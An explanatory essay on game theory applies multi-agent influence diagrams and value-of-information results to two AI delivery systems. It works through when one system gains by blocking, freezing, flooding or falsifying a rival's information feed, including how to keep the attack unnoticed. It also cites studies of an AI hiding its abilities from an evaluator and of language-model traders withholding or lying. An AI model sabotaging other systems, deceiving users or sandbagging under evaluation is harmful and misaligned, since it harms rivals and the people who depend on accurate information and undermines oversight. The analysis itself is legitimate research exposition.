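The diagram has no arrow directly from the clear road to B's decision, so B has only the information in its feed. It also has no arrow directly from the cut to A's payoff, so cutting the feed doesn't benefit A in itself. Since A takes the clear road whether or not it cuts the feed, the cut can benefit A only through what B then does.

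A dotted arrow in a MAID marks something a decision maker can observe, and the value of that information is how much the decision maker's best achievable payoff falls when the arrow is deleted. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call an observation material if the payoff falls at all. They also proved that, at least for games with a single decision, the graph alone is enough to identify every observation whose value must be zero whatever the probabilities and payoffs. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades. School quality affects grades and gender does not, so the predictor can benefit from knowing an applicant's school but not their gender.

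### Four reasons to care about a decision

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, looked for every kind of reason an agent in a MAID could have for preferring one action to another. They found four:

- **Direct effect.** The agent's action changes its own payoff without passing through anyone else's decision. A takes the clear road because the clear road pays.
- **Manipulation.** The agent changes what another agent stands to gain, so that the other chooses something that suits the first. A might book all the loading bays on the clear road, so that B, seeing the bookings, has less reason to go there.
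- **Signaling.** The agent knows something that matters to another agent and acts so as to convey it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues use the case of a worker who goes to university partly because an employer's hiring system can see the degree but not whether the worker is diligent.
- **Revealing-denying.** The agent acts on what another can observe, in order to change what it then does. This is A's reason for cutting off B's feed.

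Pfeffer and Gal proved that if agents never act on distinctions that make no difference to their payoffs, an agent with none of these reasons doesn't care which action it takes. They also proved a partial converse, that if one of the patterns is present, the agent does care under some set of payoffs. A pattern in the diagram therefore shows that a motive is possible, but whether the agent has one depends on the actual payoffs.

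An analysis that drops decisions with no reasoning pattern can miss some equilibria, as a card game in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) shows. One player sees a card, which is equally likely to be high, medium or low, and tells a second player what it is, truthfully or not. The second player wins $30 for naming the card correctly. The first earns $10 if the second names high, $5 for medium and $1 for low, whatever the card is. Because the first player always wants the second to name high, its message carries no information, none of the four patterns applies, and the second player may as well ignore it. But in another equilibrium, the first player always says "high" and the second always believes it. The second loses nothing, since high is as good a guess as any, and the first earns $10 instead of about $5.

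### What has to be true for denial to pay

Revealing-denying needs an unbroken chain from A's act to A's payoff, and the chain has three links. A's act must change what B observes, the observation must bear on B's payoff, and B's choice must affect A's payoff. Small changes to the routing example break the links one at a time:

| Change to the example | Broken link | A's payoff if it leaves the feed alone | A's payoff if it cuts the feed |
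|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6 | 8 |
| The feed A can reach is one B no longer reads | A's act doesn't change what B observes | 6 | 6 |
| B has a delivery on one road and must take it | the feed doesn't bear on B's payoff | 8 | 8 |
| The clear road is wide enough to pay 10 each when shared | B's choice doesn't affect A | 10 | 10 |

In the last three rows, A has no reason to interfere with the feed. If it did so anyway, perhaps to free up disk space, any harm to B would be a side effect.

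Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, turned these conditions into a test that a computer can run quickly on a large diagram. The program first looks for a path from A's act to one of B's decisions that doesn't pass through any other decision. If A has to persuade a third system to stop forwarding the feed, A's motive concerns that system first, and the program has to look for it there. Next, the program checks that B's decision leads to A's payoff. Finally, it looks for a path from A's act to B's payoff along which two arrows meet head to head. In the routing example, the cut and the clear road both have arrows into B's feed, and the clear road also has an arrow to B's payoff. A can interfere at the meeting point because the reading there depends on both the road conditions and A's act.

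The path doesn't count if B already gets the same information from something else that B sees and A's act can't influence. For example, if B passes a road sign that always shows which way is clear, A can't keep B from knowing.

When all three links are in place, A may still prefer to leave the feed working, or even to repair it, because under some payoffs A does better when its rival is well informed. The pattern covers both helping another agent get information and preventing it from doing so.

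A diagram can thus show, before anyone withholds information, who could gain by doing so. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, imagine an intelligence agency whose staff collect reports and pass them to their superiors. Either none of the staff is working against the agency or exactly two are. Computing all the equilibria would take a great deal of work, so the researchers first suspect staff whose decisions involve manipulation, signaling or revealing-denying. The method doesn't need exact payoffs, but without them it can only show who would have an opportunity, and in a busy organisation that may be nearly everyone who handles a report.

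Everitt and colleagues describe a similar idea for a single agent. They say an agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can raise its own payoff by influencing that thing. Their example is a recommendation system that could earn more clicks by shifting users' opinions. If B's habits never changed, A's interest in B's feed would be this kind of incentive. But the single-agent version leaves out B's response, and B may find another feed.

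### Unreliable feeds

Real feeds make mistakes. Suppose B's feed names the clear road with probability q, where q is at least 1/2, and A's own feed is still always right. B follows its feed. With probability q it joins A on the clear road and both earn 6. Otherwise B earns nothing and A earns 10. So

B expects 6q

A expects 6q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4q

Without any feed, B is right half the time, which is the same as q = 1/2, and A expects 8. Removing a feed of accuracy q therefore gains A

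8 − (10 − 4q) = 4q − 2

A gains more by disabling B's feed when the feed is more accurate. The gain is 2 for a perfect feed, 1.2 for one that is right 80% of the time, and nothing for one no better than a coin toss. B loses one and a half times as much, or 6q − 3 for a feed that is right with probability q. If disabling the feed takes effort or risk equivalent to losing 1, A should do it only if the feed is right more than three-quarters of the time.

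By the same algebra, A gains another 0.4 for each drop of 0.1 in the accuracy of B's information, whether the feed disappears or only gets worse. If A falsifies the feed, B's accuracy can fall below one half, so A may gain more by doing so than by cutting the feed off.

### Backup feeds

If B has several feeds, A's gain depends on how accurate B remains after the cut. Suppose each feed is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. B follows the majority and tosses a coin if the feeds are tied.

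With two feeds, both are right 64% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time. The coin toss is right in half of those disagreements, so B is right 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, the same as with one feed. With three feeds, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

| Feeds B has | B's accuracy | A's gain from removing one | A's gain from removing all |
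|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.384 | 1.584 |

If nobody interferes, B expects 4.8 with or without the second feed, so the usual formula gives that feed a value of zero. If A is going to remove one feed, B is left with 3 if it had one feed and 4.8 if it had two, so the second feed is worth 1.8. Valuing B's feeds one at a time, on past performance, would miss this and lead B to cancel the subscription that protects it best.

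A could still remove every feed. Suppose each cut reduces A's payoff by the same amount. With one feed, A benefits overall from cutting it if that reduction is less than 1.2. With two feeds, the limit falls to 0.6 per cut. With three, it falls only to about 0.53, because the third feed also makes B more accurate, so A gains more by removing them all. Most of the protection in this example comes from having a second feed.

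These figures depend on the feeds failing separately. Two services that resell pictures from the same cameras count as one feed for A, because a single cut at the cameras removes both.

B may also be able to learn from A's own movements, a source A can't easily remove. In the routing example, both systems choose at the same moment. If B could wait and see which way A's van went, it would follow, and both would earn 6 with or without B's feed. A couldn't mislead B without driving to the blocked road and earning nothing. To gain from disabling the feed, A would also need to hide its movements, which may be harder.

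### Why blinding a rival never hurts in a zero-sum game

In the routing example, A happens to gain. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who damages only the rival's information cannot end up worse off as a result. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found the exact conditions under which one arrangement of who knows what is at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, stated the practical consequence that a player is better off when its own information improves or the opponent's worsens. "Better off" includes no change, since the opponent may lose information it had no use for.

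Pęski's conditions use the idea of garbling, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Garbling a signal means replacing it with a noisier version made by randomly altering the original, for instance by passing on the true reading half the time and the result of a coin toss otherwise. Removing a feed is the extreme case, in which B gets the same blank reading every day.

The reason the rule holds is short. Anything B can do with a garbled signal, it could also do with the original, by scrambling the original itself and acting on the result. Garbling therefore takes strategies away from B and never gives it new ones. In a zero-sum game, A's equilibrium payoff is the most that A can guarantee itself against whatever B does:

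value to A = max over A's strategies of (min over B's strategies of A's payoff)

B picks the strategy that is worst for A. If B has fewer strategies to pick from, the worst one left can't be worse for A than the worst one before. Each of A's strategies therefore guarantees A at least as much as it did, so the most A can guarantee itself doesn't fall.

The argument fails if the payoffs are not zero-sum, because B is no longer trying to hurt A as much as possible, and a confused B may hurt A by accident.

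Like the delivery game, the routing example becomes zero-sum if each system cares only about its lead over the other. When both are informed, the lead is 0. If A cuts off B's feed, A leads by 10 on half of the mornings and by 0 on the rest, an average of 5. Cutting the feed is therefore worth 5 to A when it wants to win, compared with 2 when it wants earnings, so an instruction to beat the competitor makes the sabotage more attractive.

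Gensbittel and colleagues also showed how to calculate the most that a change in information can be worth in any zero-sum game whose payoffs stay within fixed limits. When the limits are −10 and 10, hiding from B which of two equally likely roads is clear can be worth at most 10 to A. This maximum is reached in a game where A scores 10 if B names the wrong road and −10 if B names the right one, because cutting off B's feed raises A's average score from −10 to 0. In the contest over leads, cutting off the feed is worth half the maximum, because B's mistakes put A ahead but B's correct choices only bring the two level.

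Pęski's guarantee covers attacks that leave the attacker's own information intact. If A and B read the same sensor and A breaks it, A loses that information too. In some zero-sum games, this would leave A worse off, such as one in which only A's guess counts. For the same reason, a system that depends on a shared log has less to gain from wiping it than a system that keeps a private copy.

### When the rival doesn't know it can lose the feed

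So far B has known that its feed was gone. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, points out that the effect of a disruption in one firm's production depends on how the other firms adapt and whether they know about it. The effect of cutting off B's feed likewise depends on how B adapts and whether it knows about the cut.

Suppose B has a main feed that is always right and a spare that is right 80% of the time. A freezes the main feed, so it keeps showing an old reading. If B realises this, it switches to the spare and earns 4.8, while A earns 6.8, only 0.8 more than before. If B doesn't know that a feed can be frozen, it keeps following the main feed and never uses the spare. The old reading matches today's clear road half the time, so B earns 3 and A earns 8, a gain of 2 for A. Of that gain, 1.2 comes from B not knowing that such an attack exists.

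Ordinary game theory can't describe this case, because it assumes that every player knows every available move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops that assumption. In the opening example, one player can stop the game, which pays each player 1, or pass the turn to the other. The second player has a reply that would make passing worthwhile for the first. The first player passes if it knows about that reply. Otherwise, it sees only a reply that leaves it with nothing, so it stops. The usual equilibrium, in which the first player passes, is then a poor prediction of its behavior.

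Halpern and Rêgo therefore describe the game separately as each player sees it. In their generalised equilibrium, each player has a strategy for every version of the game it might believe it is playing, and each strategy is a best response within that version. Halpern and Rêgo proved that such an equilibrium always exists. In the frozen-feed case, B is unaware that the feed could be frozen, so its best response is to follow the feed. A knows that it can freeze the feed and that B is unaware of this, so its best response is to freeze it.

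Their theory also lets a player become aware of new moves during play. This is a risk for A, because using the attack may teach B that it exists. The feed was always right before, so it soon looks odd when it is wrong half the time. The chance that a frozen feed goes five mornings without an error is 1 in 32. Once B sees errors, it has good reason to try its spare, and if it does, A's gain falls back to 0.8. The attack stays secret longer if B can't easily check how its choices turned out.

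B may also suspect that there are attacks it hasn't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo model this "awareness of unawareness" by adding a virtual move to the player's picture of the game, with a rough estimate of what would follow. For B, the virtual move might be "something happens to the main feed". Even this vague suspicion can justify keeping a spare. If B would notice a failure, the spare raises its payoff from 3 to 4.8 when one occurs. If keeping the spare lowers B's payoff by 0.3 regardless, it is still worthwhile once B puts the chance of failure above one in six.

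The attacker can also be wrong. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, represent each agent's picture of the game as a separate MAID and allow for several pictures with different probabilities. They also distinguish an agent's best strategy from what it will actually do, since people and programs often follow habits. In their baseball example, each manager gives a 70% chance that the other will follow expert advice and a 30% chance that the other will work out the best reply. Suppose A likewise gives a 70% chance that B keeps trusting the frozen feed and a 30% chance that it switches to the spare. A then expects to gain 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.64. If B in fact checks its feeds every morning, A gains only 0.8, so it loses money if the attack costs 1.

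When both sides have mistaken beliefs, they can reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes an AI system that a human is testing for honesty. The system believes that the human is testing for dangerous abilities, and doesn't know that the human can already see how capable it is. A capable system would therefore hide its abilities to pass, and the human would see the lie and refuse to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system believes it is in. The same is true of the frozen feed, because B would do better to use its spare in the real game, and nobody has frozen anything in the game B believes it is in.

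Foxabbott and colleagues suggest predicting such outcomes by working up from the most deeply nested belief. In the routing example, A thinks that B thinks both feeds are safe, so A expects B to follow the main feed, and A's best response is to freeze it. The method gives a definite answer only if the analyst knows what each side believes about the other. When two AI agents come from different companies, those beliefs may be harder to find out than the payoffs.

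## When cutting off a rival's information backfires

Pęski proved that in a zero-sum game, an attacker can't end up worse off by damaging only its rival's information. But few rivalries between AI systems are purely zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the same attack can leave the attacker worse off, and it can even help the rival.

### A blind rival makes costly mistakes

In the routing example, A gained from cutting off B's feed because B sometimes took the blocked road and left the clear one free. Now suppose B's van gets stuck whenever it takes the blocked road, and the recovery truck then delays A's later deliveries, so that A loses d each time. Without a feed, B takes the blocked road on half of the mornings, so A expects 8 − d/2, compared with 6 if it leaves the feed alone. Cutting off the feed helps A only if d is below 4.

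If B's feed is right with probability q, A expects 6q + (10 − d)(1 − q) while the feed works. Cutting it off changes A's payoff by

(4 − d)(q − 1/2)

The feed's accuracy affects how much A gains or loses by cutting it, but not whether cutting it helps A. When d exceeds 4, A loses most by cutting B's most accurate feed, and would also benefit from repairing a broken one. If d = 6, A would gain 1 by restoring a perfect feed.

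This reversal can't happen if each system aims only to maximize its lead over the other. If d is below 10, an informed B takes the clear road, and cutting off its feed raises A's average lead from 0 to (10 − d)/2. If d is above 10, an informed B does better by getting stuck on purpose every morning, since that puts A behind. Without the feed, B gets stuck on only half of the mornings, so the attack helps A in this case too. In the general-sum version, B uses its feed to avoid getting stuck, which also benefits A.

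So for any d between 4 and 10, the attack reduces the number of parcels A delivers but improves its lead. An agent would therefore cut the feed if told to beat the competitor, but not if told to deliver parcels.

A poorly informed rival is also hard to predict, which matters when two systems need to coordinate. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) gives an example in which two players each decide whether to invest in a project. The project's quality θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2 (any middle value between 0.5 and 1 would also work). A player who invests earns θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. A player who doesn't invest earns 0.

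Player 1 knows θ exactly. Player 2 gets only a signal, which is always "bad" when θ is −1, always "good" when θ is 2, and equally likely to be either when θ is 0.75. In the only equilibrium, player 2 follows its signal and player 1 invests unless θ is −1. When θ is 0.75, player 1 therefore invests without knowing whether player 2 will, and earns an average of 0.25, while player 2, which knows less about θ, earns 0.375.

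If player 2 also knew the quality, both could invest in the middle case and earn 0.75 each. By blurring player 2's signal, player 1 would lose two-thirds of its own payoff in that case. But two fully informed players could also end up in a second equilibrium where neither invests, and the blurred signal is better than that outcome.

### Both systems use the same source

If A and B read the same feed, A does worse by breaking it, because neither then knows which road is clear. If they guess independently, each expects 4 instead of 6. If they have agreed to take different roads, exactly one of them is on the clear road each morning and earns 10, so each expects 5, still less than 6.

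This changes if A has a spare feed of its own. If the spare is right with probability r and B has no spare, A expects 8r, so A gains from breaking the shared feed only if r is greater than three-quarters.

In some games, however, everyone gains when a shared source disappears. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) retells a card game in which two players guess whether a card is red or black, the first one aloud. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. Hiding the card from both players therefore raises each one's expected payoff by $1. The first player can't get this gain by hiding the card from only the second,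 who would repeat the first player's guess, so both would still get $2.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives a larger example. Every morning 4,000 drivers choose between two routes, each with one road that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes a minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, and the trip takes 65 minutes. Then a new highway links the two roads that slow with traffic, and crossing it takes 4 minutes. Every driver now uses both of those roads, and the trip takes 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back alone, because that would take 85 minutes.

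Suppose the highway is open on only one day in ten. Drivers who don't know whether it is open don't risk the detour, and their trip takes 65 minutes. Drivers with a reliable bulletin all take the highway when it is open, so their trip takes 66.9 minutes on average. The bulletin makes every driver slower on average, although each one is right to act on it.

Players can also disagree about whether an information source should exist. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2025) studies networks of agents with reasons to coordinate and finds that some are worse off when their neighbours learn what others know.

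Such cases need some conflict of interest. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) proved that if one outcome is best for every player at once, that outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. The routing example with a wide clear road, where both vans earn 10, is a game of this kind. The researchers also proved a partial converse, that for any range of possible payoffs without such a shared best outcome, there is a game in which at least one player does better with less information.

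### Information can hurt its holder

Sometimes a system is better off not seeing what its rival does. Suppose that A and B both supply the same product, and A chooses its output first. These payoffs come from Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, by way of Bertschinger and colleagues:

| | B produces little | B produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| A produces a lot | A 5, B 2 | A 3, B 1 |
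| A produces a normal amount | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B can see A's choice, B's best reply to high output is to produce little, and its best reply to normal output is to match it. A therefore chooses high output and earns 5. If B can't see A's choice, A earns more from normal output whatever B does. B knows this, so both choose normal output and earn 4 each. If A blinded B, A would lose 1 and B would gain 2, because A's high output can pressure B to produce less only if B sees it.

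B would even gain by breaking its own sensor, provided A knew. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to calling this a negative value of information, because the comparison is between two different games. He showed that if both situations belong to one larger game and only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off. On this view, B suffers because A knows that B can see. If B didn't notice the attack, though, and kept reading an old report of high output, it would keep producing little, and A could switch to normal output and earn 6.

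#### How general the effect is

Bertschinger and colleagues describe a game by a list of adjustable numbers, such as the two error rates of B's sensor, and choose some measure of how much information the sensor carries. They proved that some small adjustment to these numbers increases the information and lowers a player's expected payoff, unless the information and the payoff rise fastest in exactly the same direction. Exact agreement is rare, so nearly every game allows such an adjustment, including zero-sum games.

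The theorem has several conditions:

- The payoff and the information measure must both vary smoothly, and neither may be at a flat point.
- If the game has several equilibria, the players must stay on the same one as it shifts.
- The adjustment may go in any direction.

Because of that last condition, the theorem doesn't show that blinding a rival usually helps the rival. An attacker that deletes a feed or adds noise to it can only garble it, and garbling never helps a lone decision maker. The theorem covers lone decision makers as well because it allows one kind of error to be traded for another, so a sensor can become more informative overall while making more of the most harmful mistakes.

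A second theorem gives conditions under which everyone loses from more information, or gains from less. One condition is that some small adjustment hurts all the players at once, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Bertschinger and colleagues checked the output game numerically, with a noisy sensor and slightly irrational players. Everywhere on the equilibrium that favours A most, they found adjustments that reduced the sensor's capacity and benefited both players, but they found none on the neighbouring equilibrium.

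#### Partial blindness

A might blur B's view of A's output instead of blocking it completely. Bagwell found that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. If B is certain that A produces a lot, it treats any report of normal output as an error and still produces little. A would then do better by producing a normal amount, so B can't stay certain that A produces a lot.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If A's choice is slightly random, B has a reason to take the reports seriously, and when there is little noise the game has an equilibrium close to the one without noise. If B's sensor is wrong one time in ten, A produces a lot 90% of the time in that equilibrium and earns 4.875 on average, compared with 4 in the equilibrium without random choices. The same small attack could therefore remove almost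 none of A's advantage or all of it, depending on which equilibrium is played.

Evidence is mixed on which equilibrium to expect. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which experienced human players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games a small cost of looking produces the same payoffs as if the second mover couldn't look at all. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that fully preserves the first mover's advantage in contests where the second mover pays for a more precise view.

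### People who rely on both systems lose

People often consult several AI systems whose makers have different interests, and competition between the systems can protect these users. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first published in 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues work out when this happens. In their main example, a doctor consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI wants good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Every drug has one maker, so if all the makers take part, these biases cancel out in the average.

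The general condition is that the user's objective lies close to the convex hull of the AIs' objectives, meaning that some weighted average of theirs nearly equals hers. For weights wᵢ that are at least zero and add up to 1, and some constant c,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a that the user might take and every state of the world y. Here u is the user's payoff, Uᵢ is the payoff of AI number i, and ε is the largest error. No single AI has to be close to the user's objective, and nobody has to know the weights.

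In the game, each AI provider first commits to a rule for how its model will converse, as a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user learns these rules, decides how to question the models, and then acts. Her action determines everyone's payoff. In any Nash equilibrium among the providers, she gets at least

(what she would get with one perfectly aligned AI) − 2ε

In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is nearly the user's payoff, so a switch that helped her much would also help at least one of them. She must therefore already be doing almost as well as she could.

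This argument works only if the switch leads to the same result whichever provider makes it. This is true if the aligned rule would tell the user her best action. Collina and colleagues drop the requirement in a version where the user tests all the models and then picks one. They also prove a weaker guarantee for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and chooses slightly at random.

The experiments mainly test the convex-hull condition. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under an instruction to judge like an ordinary person, and these ratings represented the user. A hundred rewordings of the instruction represented the imperfect AIs. The best weighted average of the hundred had about 52% less error than the best single one. With real people's film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. A plain average did worse than the best single AI on the films, so the weights matter.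 A test with survey answers from people and nine language models also favoured weighted combinations.

In small simulated games with up to six AIs, the user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level, and adding a second AI raised it substantially in most cases. Collina and colleagues describe these tests as stylised, and their theory assumes that users draw correct conclusions and that providers reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute.

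#### If one AI silences another

Collina and colleagues don't model providers that attack each other, so this paragraph is an inference from their assumptions. An AI that silences a competitor removes that competitor's objective from the average, and the remaining biases may no longer cancel out. The attack also breaks their proof, which requires every provider to be free to switch to the aligned rule. If the user doesn't know about the attack, she will misinterpret the competitor's silence.

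In one of their examples, a judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor AI earns 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent, and nothing for acquittals. A defence AI earns 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty, and nothing for convictions. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so the condition holds and competition brings out the truth. Without the defence, the prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge already leans towards conviction. Without the prosecutor, the defence identifies every innocent defendant but passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent too.

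| | Judge | Prosecutor AI | Defence AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge hears both | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| The prosecutor silences the defence | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| The defence silences the prosecutor | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Each AI gains 1/3 by silencing the other, and the judge loses 1/3 whichever one is silenced. The attack backfires only if the judge can find out and stop listening to the attacker, or if the attacker's objective includes serving the judge well.

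Depriving a competitor of information can do similar damage even if it can still communicate with users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and to providers that know different things. Its guarantee holds for every user if providers tailor their models to each one. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, some equilibria give users no useful information, and a new user can disrupt a market that worked before. Even with personalization, the guarantee is only that users do as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI that knows what all the providers know in common. This seems to imply that when one provider loses its data, the guarantee weakens for everyone, including users of providers that still have theirs.

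### Testing whether an attack pays

To decide whether an attack pays, A should compare its payoff now with its payoff after B and everyone else have adjusted to the attack. In the routing example, if A's own information is right with probability r after the attack and B is left guessing, the attack pays if

8r − d/2 − c > 6

where c covers the effort and risk of the attack and the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose that A breaks a shared feed, has a spare that is right 90% of the time, and loses 1 whenever B gets stuck. Then A expects 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.7 before counting c, so the attack pays only if c is below 0.7. In games where A moves first, it also has to subtract whatever it earned by letting B see its move, which was 1 in the output game. Losses to people such as the judge don't enter the calculation unless A's objective counts them.

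## Withholding, blocking, flooding and falsifying information

The condition for a profitable attack puts its effort, its risk and any retaliation into one number, c. That number depends largely on how A spoils B's information. A can keep back something that only A knows, disable B's feed, bury it in junk, or make it report the wrong road. A can also leave the feed alone and distort the results from which B learns. In the routing example, where A expects 6 if it doesn't interfere, the methods compare as follows:

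| Method | What A needs | What B notices | What A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | information that B gets only from A | often nothing | 8 |
| Blocking | access to the feed or to the line that carries it | silence | 8 |
| Flooding | permission to send into the channel | delay and clutter, which can look like ordinary traffic | up to 8, less if the flood also slows A's feed |
| Distorting B's results | influence over how B's trials turn out | poor results, but not their cause | no gain at first, more later if B gives up |
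| Falsifying | control over what the feed reports | nothing, until an outcome contradicts a report | up to 10 while B believes the feed, at most 8 once B knows how often it is wrong |

### Withholding

Withholding information is the easiest method because A only has to stay silent, but it works only if B depends on A for that information. The two delivery systems have their own feeds, so neither loses anything when the other withholds what it knows. Traders are more vulnerable because each may know something that would change what the others pay.

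Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had teams of three language-model agents trade a contract that paid 1 if a company's profit would pass a target and 0 if not. Each agent privately learned one or two facts, such as whether sales in a particular country would exceed 1 million, and the three agents' facts together were enough to determine the answer. The agents took turns buying or selling, and each trade moved the price, which served as a public estimate of the probability that profit would pass the target. With each trade, the agent wrote a private justification that only it could read later, and in some markets it also wrote a public comment. The main experiment covered 3,500 markets and eight models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash.

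The private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40, a gap Galanis calls information hoarding. Word count is a rough measure of secrecy, since a justification is naturally longer than a public comment. Gemini 3 Flash provided a better measure by classifying whether each comment revealed the agent's private fact, left it out or stated the opposite. Agents concealed more when the puzzle was harder. Instructing them to maximise profit over all their rounds, instead of only the current one, barely changed what they disclosed. When agents received a summary of earlier results, including the finding that public comments had no effect on accuracy, the gap widened by about 15 words, and they withheld and lied more.

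The agents don't seem to have planned their silence. An agent with no later trades loses nothing by revealing what it knows, yet agents trading first or second in the order were no more truthful, or only slightly more, at their own last trade. Agents became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that the market would run for nine rounds. The trader acting in round 6 of such a market still had a trade to come, so telling the truth could cost it money. Galanis reads this as evidence that the agents react to salient round numbers and don't work backwards from the end.

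The hoarding also hid less than one might expect. Allowing comments made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the final price, because trades reveal information too. An agent that sells at a high price shows the others that it probably knows something bad. In the two easier kinds of market, the typical final price was almost exactly right. In the hardest kind, each agent knew two of the three facts, and the contract paid only if exactly two of them were true. The typical price there ended near 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models got every market of the second-easiest kind right but only 16.7% of the hardest, where two-thirds of prices still ended near 0.5.

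A system withholding information may have to disguise its actions as well as its words, which usually puts it at some disadvantage. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which two attackers run at a target guarded by a single rotating turret. The turret doesn't know whether the attackers are fast or slow. From some starting positions, turning one way catches both attackers if they are slow and neither if they are fast, while turning the other way catches exactly one in either case. Fast attackers can force the turret to guess by moving at the slow speed. They also lose ground by doing so, and the paper works out the starting positions from which the deception can still succeed.

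Agents that fail to share information aren't necessarily hiding it, either. In a test where the agents weren't rivals, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts got nearly every case right. Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows.

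### Blocking

Blocking takes more access than withholding, but A doesn't have to be the source of the information. Jamming a satellite signal, for example, requires only a transmitter in the right place. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) cites a long episode of GPS jamming in the Baltic region that disrupted navigation for hundreds of aircraft.

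In their game, a defender tries to reach a goal while an attacker tries to stop it. At each step, the defender chooses a move and a set of sensors to consult. The attacker sees where the defender is and which sensors it has chosen, then jams some of those sensors. The defender reads the remaining ones and chooses its next move. Both players' choices therefore affect what the defender can observe at each step, whereas ordinary models fix this in advance.

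Udupa and colleagues then give the defender a sensor that the attacker doesn't know about. Using the sensor reveals it, and after a delay the attacker can jam it too. The hidden sensor matters most where the defender can be certain of reaching the goal by revealing it at the right moment, but could not be certain if the attacker knew about every sensor from the start. Their algorithm first finds the positions from which the defender is sure to win during the delay, then works out how to reach one of them. They also proved that a defender who wants certainty gains nothing by departing from the behaviour the attacker expects without using the hidden sensor.

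The same reasoning applies to the spare feed in the routing example. If A needs two mornings to find and disable a feed that B has just begun to use, B gets two mornings of good data from it and should save them for its most valuable deliveries. The model favors B by assuming that the defender knows how long the attacker's delay will be. It also assumes that the attacker can see every sensor its rival consults, which few real attackers can do.

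Blocking is easy to notice, and its timing can reveal the information being withheld. Suppose A disables B's feed only on mornings when the river road is clear, because A likes to have that road to itself. Once B sees the pattern, it can infer from a dead feed that the river road is clear and take it. To hide the pattern, A also has to block the feed on mornings when it gains little by doing so, which takes more effort and gives B more chances to find out who is responsible.

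### Flooding

Flooding leaves an information source working but overwhelms whoever reads it. The best-documented form is quote stuffing on electronic stock exchanges. An exchange publishes each new, changed or cancelled order, and traders' computers read this stream to follow prices. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists quote stuffing as an indicator of market manipulation. It describes the practice as entering large numbers of orders, cancellations or updates to create uncertainty for others, slow them down or hide the trader's own strategy.

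According to *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (2019), only sophisticated traders with a direct connection to the exchange flood it with orders, and the technique exploits bottlenecks in the way ordinary investors process data. The sender doesn't have to break into any system, because every message in the flood is permitted. It also knows which orders are its own and can ignore them, while its victims can't. Otherwise, the flood would hurt the sender about as much as anyone else who reads the same stream.

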